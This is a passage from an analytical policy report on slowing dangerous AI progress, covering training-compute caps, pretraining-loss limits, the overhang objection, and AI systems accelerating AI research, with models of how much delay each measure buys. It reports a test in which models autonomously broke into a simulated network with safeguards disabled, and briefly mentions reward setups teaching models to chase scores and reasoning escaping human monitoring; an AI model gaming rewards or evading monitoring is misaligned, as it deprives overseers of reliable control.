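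GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

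The test is useful evidence of a jump because AISI also gave it to the older model. The success rate rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so late testing can't be the whole explanation. AISI's surprise is also some evidence, since few people are better placed to guess how long such a network would last.

Other tests show a large improvement without such a clean break. Irregular, a security company that evaluated GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI, used 226 challenges of graded difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). Zero Energy has a single hard target, so a similar improvement showed up there as a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. Claude Mythos Preview had also already beaten both of AISI's earlier ranges, so there was reason to expect a model to beat the next one,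 though perhaps not on the first try.

In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had therefore seen the danger in time to make a decision about release. It is not public whether anyone at the company had foreseen the danger before the training run began, when a training cap would have had to apply.

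The test also can't show why Astra is better. A larger training run, better methods and more post-training are all possible reasons, and a training cap would have blocked only the larger run.

### What a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP catches

A cap also needs a threshold that separates dangerous runs from harmless ones. Several existing laws use 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models or developers they cover. In 2025, two groups forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds.

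Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the compute used in each future year's largest training run from spending on chips, computing power per dollar and the length of runs. It then divides compute among the year's other models in roughly the historical pattern and counts how many exceed each threshold. The first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection was about 10 with slow investment and about 80 with very fast investment.

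*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a different method and estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. It also considers a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit an agency with a fixed staff. It would not work as a cap, because the limit would rise with every record.

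Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest that a fixed compute threshold may miss some of the most important models. In 2025 the worry was that such a threshold would soon catch too many models for a regulator to handle. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, citing Kaplan's post, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records for ability. Many took far less, and backslashN notes that the company's figure includes post-training.

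The word "most" allows exceptions. Nesov points out that Anthropic's very largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement. If they did, a cap at that level would have blocked the strongest models but allowed the rest.

Anthropic's disclosure casts some doubt on the data behind the forecasts, though it doesn't refute them, because they counted well-known models from all developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power the company's models need, so earlier estimates may have placed some models above the threshold when they belonged below it. Even an exact count would help a regulator estimate the workload but would be a poor guide to danger, because the models above the threshold aren't necessarily the dangerous ones.

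Kaplan thinks a developer with no restrictions on its research might even stay at the frontier without ever doing a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ would forbid almost nothing a leading company needs to do, while Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ would still restrict it heavily. Anthropic prefers rules based on ability to rules based on compute, which is a reason for some caution about its argument. But the company also revealed a commercial secret, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. McCandlish expects that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

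### Getting the same ability from a smaller run

A frontier model may need less training compute than its predecessors, both because methods have improved and because pretraining no longer accounts for most of the difference between one model and the next. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the developer rewards good answers, can make a model reliable at something it did only occasionally after pretraining.

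OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a pretraining loss of 0.904, and o3 had one of 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger pretraining run, had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher.

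The index scores are rough because the models were not all tested under the same settings, but the history of OpenAI's releases supports the same conclusion. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, but it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

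More inference weakens the link further. Suppose a model finds a way into a server in 5% of its attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting in at least once, with no further training. A developer could also let the model reason for longer within each attempt, or run many copies on different parts of the problem. Extra inference helps most where success is easy to check, as in hacking, and less where testing an idea requires a laboratory experiment.

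Developers could not get around Pachocki's limit on loss through more efficient pretraining, as they could with a training cap, because it would apply however little compute they needed to reach a given loss. But it would not restrict reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems under the same limit. They also think a company could cheat by making a capable model's loss look worse. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

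Kaplan's main fear is that a limit on pretraining would push companies into heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which would be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a careless reward in any one of them can teach a model to chase scores or worse. He acknowledges that more pretraining carries a risk too. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out reasoning that people could monitor. But he expects monitoring models to improve as well, and thinks unrestrained reinforcement learning is the greater danger. Kaplan has a close view of the evidence, but the audit scores of four models are not enough to settle the question.

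A cap on total training compute is less exposed to this problem because it can count reinforcement learning. The cap would have to be well below 10²⁶ FLOP to make much difference, since Anthropic's figures already include post-training, and it would still not limit the compute used for inference.

A low cap may do more than these examples suggest, because many improvements in method work well only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. It might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If many methods behave like this, a developer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have less compute, benefit less from the frontier's best methods, and find it harder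 to discover new ones.

A low cap that covered everyone would probably delay a sudden jump, because it would rule out the largest step a developer could take at once. A cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP would more likely alter the scenario, so that the dangerous ability came from post-training or inference on a model the cap allowed.

### The overhang objection

A cap may also lead to the sudden jump it was meant to prevent. Companies keep buying chips while the cap is in force, so the largest run they could do increasingly exceeds the largest run the cap allows. This unused capacity is called an overhang, and companies can use it all at once when the cap ends.

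Suppose that the computing power available for a single run triples every year, and that a cap holds runs at today's size for two years. Available computing power grows ninefold in that time, so the first run after the cap can be nine times as large as any before it. Without the cap, developers would have reached that size in two threefold steps and could have studied the intermediate model.

The size of the largest run afterwards depends on whether progress resumes at its old rate or catches up. The table gives the size under each assumption, with today's largest run as 1.

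| Years from now | No cap | Cap for two years, then the old rate | Cap for two years, then catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (cap ends) | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 | 81 |

If growth resumes at the old rate, the world stays two years behind where it would have been, and no step is larger than usual. With catch-up, the delay is gone by the time the cap ends, and the ninefold step is more likely to bring surprises than a threefold one, so catch-up is the worst case for the danger of a sudden jump. The two years could still have been useful if people used them to improve their tests and safeguards.

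How much unused capacity builds up under a cap depends on what the cap limits. Under a limit on FLOP, developers can use better methods immediately in the runs they are allowed, so mainly chips accumulate. Under a limit on loss or ability, unused methods accumulate too. If methods also improved threefold a year, the first unrestricted model could have 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute of the last restricted one. Larsen and colleagues worry about this jump, and about someone leaking or stealing the unused methods in the meantime. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. A research compute cap leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models that developers have not yet used to build their successors.

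The actual jump could be smaller than ninefold, partly because companies that can't use a giant cluster for training have less reason to build one, although they would still want chips to serve customers. If the cap slowed the growth of capacity from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the first run after the cap could be only 2.25 times as large. Very large runs are also difficult to engineer, and a team that has not done a threefold run may struggle with a ninefold one.

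OpenAI may have been through something similar without any cap. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the research organisation METR, found that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power within a few months.

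If gw is right, this is the kind of catch-up that critics of a cap predict. But gw offers this only as the default hypothesis. AI systems may instead have sped up the research, or, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects, the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss as also falling more steeply in 2026, which a stall at OpenAI alone would not explain. General ability sped up much less than pretraining did, so even a real catch-up in loss may be a smaller jump in what models can do.

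The history of other technologies gives the objection less support. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 study by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, found that progress in other technologies had not caught up after a pause. The land speed record, for example, rose from 301 to 370 miles per hour between 1935 and 1939, before the Second World War stopped the attempts. At the old rate it would have passed 500 by 1947, but when John Cobb took the record again that year, he reached 394. Engineers had built far more powerful aircraft engines in the meantime, including jets, but Cobb used his pre-war car.

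Comparisons like this are only moderately reassuring about AI. Hardly anyone was waiting to put a jet engine in a car in 1947, whereas AI companies would have chips, staff and investors ready on the day a cap ended. The war also took away engineers and money, which a training cap would not do. Full catch-up is not inevitable, but it is more likely for AI than in most of the historical cases.

The best reply to the overhang objection is that a government could lift the cap gradually. In the example, it could let the maximum run triple each year after the second. Developers would then follow the column for the old rate, and no model would be more than three times as large as the last. Raising the limit by a factor of 1.7 every six months would allow nearly the same growth and give evaluators two chances a year to find something alarming and halt the increases. American molecular biologists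 did something comparable in the 1970s. They suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and agreed the next year to resume most of them under graded precautions. The government then relaxed the rules in stages as the feared accidents did not happen. However, the suspension was short, and there was little commercial pressure to end it.

Larsen and colleagues make the same reply and add that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. In some futures nobody ever uses the stored capacity at full speed, because the limits last or loosen gradually. That depends on the authority keeping control of the timing. Raising the cap gradually at the old rate never closes the ninefold gap between what companies could do and what the rule allows, so they will be tempted to break the rule for as long as it lasts. If the law lapsed or a court struck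 it down, the whole ninefold step would become legal overnight. For this scenario, a cap with a fixed expiry date and no plan for lifting it in steps is about the worst design, because every company knows when the giant run becomes legal and can have the chips waiting.

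## AI systems that speed up AI research

A developer can also build AI with dangerous abilities through a series of ordinary-sized training runs, if each model helps build the next one faster. Many writers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, a term that covers anything from a modest speed-up to AI research that needs no people.

### From writing code to building a successor

AI can take over research by degrees. Four arrangements mark points on the scale:

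- A researcher asks an AI system for a piece of code, checks it and decides what to do with it.
- A researcher describes an idea, and an AI agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.
- AI systems choose which ideas to test and organise the work, while people supervise and can overrule them.
- AI systems design, train and test their successor without human help.

The loop could become dangerous before AI research is fully automated, because progress may speed up well before then. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility.

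Fully automating AI research may also fail to produce runaway progress. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

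### A loop inside one company

A developer can use AI to speed up AI research entirely on its own machines. It trains a model, uses thousands of copies of it to do research, and uses the results to build a second model and then a third. If it releases only the third, a regulator who examines only released models will see one large jump in capability, and only after the first two models have already been used for AI research.

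Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the publicly released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. With the unreleased models included, progress has clearly accelerated.

No run in the series has to use a record amount of compute either. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A law that applies only to enormous runs might therefore miss the loop as completely as one that applies only to releases.

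### How the loop works

One turn of the loop has five steps:

1. People and AI systems think of changes to the company's methods and write code to test them.
2. The company's chips run the experiments. Many of the ideas fail.
3. The company adopts the changes that work, and its methods become more efficient.
4. With the better methods, the company builds a more capable model, or an equally capable one that is cheaper to run, so that the same chips can hold more copies.
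5. The new model joins the research staff, and the loop returns to the first step.

People managed steps 1 to 3 very well without much help from AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of the 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The return from step 5 to step 1 is new, and it makes the output of research one of its inputs.

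Revenue also creates a slower feedback loop. Better models earn a company more money, which it spends on chips and data to build still better models. This can sustain progress even if the research loop is weak.

### When the loop speeds up

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last, by a factor *h*. Each doubling also provides better or cheaper AI labour, which multiplies the available research effort by a factor *k*. The time a doubling takes is the work divided by the effort, so each one takes *h*/*k* times as long as the one before. The loop speeds up by itself only if *k* is greater than *h*.

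The table follows two invented companies that hire nobody and buy no chips. Both need six months for their first doubling.

| Doubling of efficiency | Loop that speeds up (*h* = 1.5, *k* = 2) | Loop that fades (*h* = 2, *k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.5 months | 8.0 months |
| Third | 3.4 months | 10.7 months |
| Fourth | 2.5 months | 14.2 months |
| Fifth | 1.9 months | 19.0 months |
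| Total for a 32-fold gain | 18 months | 58 months |

In the loop that speeds up, the doublings together never take more than 24 months, however many there are. Some other limit would have to slow this loop, because otherwise efficiency would become infinite within two years. The fading loop still makes methods 32 times as efficient in under five years, and a real company would also be adding staff and chips. Fading means only that AI's contribution isn't enough by itself to keep up the pace.

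Cunningham and colleagues estimated which case is closer to reality. In simplified form, their condition for a loop that speeds up by itself is

r × 6.5 × m > 1

where r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and m is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on Epoch AI's index. The 6.5 is the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. One more point would then have to make research at least 15% more productive. From what engineers report about their own speed-up, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then 0.59, almost exactly the strength of the fading loop in the table.

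This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency is improving tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the measured 9% already exceeds. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising. The safest reading is that the loop is near the threshold and nobody outside the companies can tell which side it is on.

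In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) puts a self-sustaining loop much further away, saying that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Another method, described by Cunningham and colleagues, can easily produce a gap of that size. It infers AI's contribution from what companies spend on running it. If AI agents took up 10% of research spending, one more index point would make research only 1.5% to 3% more productive, which is a tenth to a fifth of what the loop would need. But nobody has published the real share, and OpenAI's figure suggests that it is changing quickly.

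### How far the loop has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work, because AI may lead the more routine projects. Even so, the increase over six months is very large. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

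The best evidence on whether such systems have sped up AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

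METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. If the estimate is right, progress doubled while people were still heavily involved.

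Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR's independence is some reason to trust its judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models.

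Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule that takes effect only when the company announces a crossing could therefore start months late.

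Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that if progress doubles in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. If methods normally contribute 60% of progress and growth in training compute 40%, doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires methods to contribute 160% of the original total, or 2.7 times as much as before. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If both matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra's own range is fourfold to ninefold, which she raises to perhaps tenfold because easy ideas run out faster when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to her estimate, but METR has found that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them, so the agreement is weaker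 evidence than it seems.

### Tadepalli's reply

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks that METR gives AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that research compute, which the company uses for experiments, is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. When AI gives researchers more ideas to test, the company has a strong incentive to buy or reassign chips to test them. He uses a simple model of progress in methods:

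progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With research compute unchanged, progress becomes 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that speed-up comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying the same split to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 0.55 × 80% = 44%.

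Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. If chips were scarce or expensive, the company may have added fewer than the model implies, and AI's share would be higher. Figures on how Anthropic's research compute grew over the year would largely settle the question. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

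The two shares conflict less than they seem to. The extra chips were worth having because AI supplied more ideas, so METR could reasonably credit their effect to AI. For a legislator, the more important question is what would happen without the extra chips. In the example, a rule that held research compute at its old level would cut the speed-up from fourfold to 2.1-fold, however one divides the credit. Tadepalli therefore thinks his argument favours rules that restrict research compute.

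### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

AI labour can grow much faster than the supply of chips. If every good idea needs a large experiment, AI systems doing research will eventually spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. The dispute is about how far having more researchers, or smarter ones, can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on what the other can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the formula

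F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is labour from people and AI together. (They allow other weights than one half.) The table shows how much research effort increases when labour multiplies and compute for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
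|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They seemed to be replacing labour with compute, which gives a σ of 2.58. But frontier models were also growing, which made near-frontier experiments more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, σ came out at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

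The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but if the true ratio changed much over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong.

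Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has argued that compute is unlikely to stop the loop early. His best argument is that the number of chips doesn't fix the number of experiments. Better researchers can choose more promising ideas, test them on smaller models and stop hopeless runs sooner. With more efficient methods, it also takes less compute to train a test model of any given ability. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, better methods make the frontier model more capable too, so if the useful experiments are always the ones near the frontier, they need as much compute as before. Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large runs. Davidson's own example of a method that works four times better at scale, described earlier, shows that small experiments can mislead.

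Naam argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain their pace, so AI may have to keep getting better at research merely to prevent a slowdown. He expects progress to remain extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but sees no sudden explosion in the data. His September 2026 essay lists the absence of runaway acceleration among its evidence. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens that evidence but doesn't refute his argument, because progress can double even if the loop can't sustain itself. The model in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly makes better methods depend on investment in compute, so it rules out an explosion from software alone.

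METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But this finding applies to a company free to obtain more chips, so it doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Human judgement could also be a bottleneck, as well as compute, if AI systems can't choose good projects themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that some research tasks need people, and that the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose two stages of training each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them practically free. The total cost halves and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which the feedback loop speeds up progress for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining part.

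Scarce compute seems likely to slow the loop but unlikely to make it harmless. With a σ of 0.7, research effort can still grow nearly fourfold before it comes close to the ceiling, and a company that did four years of research in one would leave its safety staff and regulators very little time. The AI systems also wouldn't have to improve at everything to be dangerous. Progress might speed up mainly on tasks where success is easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and hacking is one of those tasks.

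### Where each control would cut the loop

A research compute cap acts on the first two steps of the loop, because experiments and AI researchers both need chips. How much the loss of experiments slows research depends on σ. Suppose AI has already multiplied research labour tenfold, and a cap then cuts the compute for experiments by 70%. The formula behind the table gives a fall in research effort of 16% if σ is 2.58, 45% if it is 1, 61% if it is 0.7 and the full 70% if it is 0. A cap achieves more when research depends more on scarce experiments, so people who expect a compute bottleneck have more reason to think that a cap would work, though less reason to fear a runaway loop.

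The cap that Larsen and Dean describe also covers the chips that run AI researchers, so its effect depends less on the disputed value of σ. If AI does nearly all the labour, cutting both uses of chips by 70% cuts research effort by about 70% in every row of the table. But the loop continues under the cap, because better methods allow more copies, or cleverer ones, to run on the permitted chips. If σ is well below 1, the shortage of experiments soon limits how much the extra copies can do. If σ is above 1, a cap delays the loop but must tighten over time to keep delaying it.

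Waiting periods act on step 5. In the hypothetical loop that speeds up, the fifth doubling takes less than two months. With a three-month wait, the company could not use a new model for research until three months after its training, however quickly it had built the model. The same wait has more effect as the loop gets faster, from little when a generation takes a year to a great deal when it takes weeks. However, the company can keep using older models in the meantime, and a single model may be good enough to make several improvements before its successor is available.

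A capability freeze goes further, because it holds the quality of AI labour constant while it lasts. But a company could still increase the quantity by using better methods to make the permitted model cheaper to run, then running ten times as many copies. Stopping the loop's growth would also require a limit on the chips that run the model.

A training cap alone affects AI research only indirectly, and could even speed it up. In Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. A company with 10²⁶ FLOP a year for research can run one experiment a year at the scale of a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If a cap limits models to 10²⁵ FLOP, the same chips can run ten full-scale experiments a year. The company would then learn faster how to make models of the permitted size more capable. However, the cap would also hold research back by keeping methods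 that work only at very large scale out of reach. A training cap aimed at this scenario therefore needs to be combined with a cap on research compute.

Requiring approval before internal use can stop the loop at step 5 if the authority acts early enough. Requiring it only before release does not affect the loop. Amodei's speed limit would not have affected the doubling that METR measured if it took effect only once AI could build its successors without people. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be more useful if it applied to every new frontier model, whether or not people still led the research.

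A ban on research into better AI methods would most directly target the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Unlike human researchers, AI systems do all their research on the company's computers, where inspectors could require a log of every instruction and experiment. The ban could therefore become easier to enforce as AI takes over more of the research, provided the company has no unmonitored chips to run it on.

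## How much delay each measure would bring

The measures under discussion in late 2026 would delay dangerous advanced AI by an estimated two days to about a year. Even a limit that acts on the right step of the research loop can cause very little delay. Forecasters estimate the delay by modelling how chips, people and AI systems produce progress, running the model with and without the limit, and comparing the arrival dates.

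### If compute sets the pace

The simplest model leaves AI researchers out. Whitfill and colleagues used one to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. (Length here means how long a skilled person would need.) Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady exponential rate. Their argument for a causal link has three steps:

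1. Time horizon depends on effective compute. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, whether it comes from more chips or better methods.
2. Methods improve through experiments, which need compute. Ideas get harder to find, so methods keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing.
3. Companies split their compute between experiments and training in roughly constant proportions, so both grow at the same rate.

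Together these steps give

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ how strongly research responds to more experiments, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. These three numbers stay fixed, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. The horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from 8-hour tasks to 128-hour tasks takes four doublings, or 56 months instead of 28.

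Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so compute explains most of the difference between them. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and the slopes were similar. A single slope for all 30 data points accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after a correction for the larger models, which had too little training data for their size.

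They don't consider this test decisive, because it included only two families, the line flattened at the top, and they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. A bigger problem is that the test covers only the first step. It holds methods constant, so it can't show whether better methods depend on more compute for experiments. If they don't, halving the growth of compute would slow progress by much less than half.

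In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which fits the idea that research needs more and more compute. But the catalogue also includes improvements that took little compute, and Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would hold back innovation.

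Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, agents would complete one-month tasks 50% of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the years of slower growth.

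Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that compute growth will slow even without new laws, because investors will want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and larger projects take longer to build. A cap imposed during such a slowdown would add less delay than a forecast based on the old growth rate suggests, because part of the delay would have happened anyway.

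The model excludes a research feedback loop, because in it extra AI researchers achieve nothing without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that the forecast applies only until such a loop takes hold. The recent doubling of progress at Anthropic suggests that one may already be taking hold. This doesn't refute the model, because compute for experiments may also have grown faster. But the forecast's dates extend a trend that ended in 2025, and they are probably too late.

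### A tenfold cut in research compute

The AI Futures Project's model includes the feedback loop and covers the "takeoff", the period from AI that can replace a company's software engineers to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. In simulations with a modified version, progress becomes about six times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8) if a developer suddenly loses nine-tenths of its research compute, which includes compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. Progress that would have taken four months then takes two years.

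The slowdown is relative to a developer whose compute stays at its present level, and it would be larger relative to one that keeps buying chips.

Progress slows by less than tenfold for two reasons. First, research falls by less than the supply of chips, because the company can start by cutting its least promising experiments. Second, a company short of chips has to rely more on better methods. When it reaches a given ability, its methods are more efficient than a chip-rich company's were at that level, so each FLOP of training achieves more.

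The size of the slowdown comes from putting these two effects together. Let *s* be the factor by which the slowed company's methods are better at a given ability. It trains with a tenth of the chips, so its models improve at *s*/10 of the normal speed. Its research effort has fallen by a factor *q*, and the remaining ideas are harder by a factor *s*^β, so its methods improve at 1/(*q* × *s*^β) of the normal speed. In the long run models and methods improve in step, so the two speeds must be equal. The slowdown *N* is then

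N = (q × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

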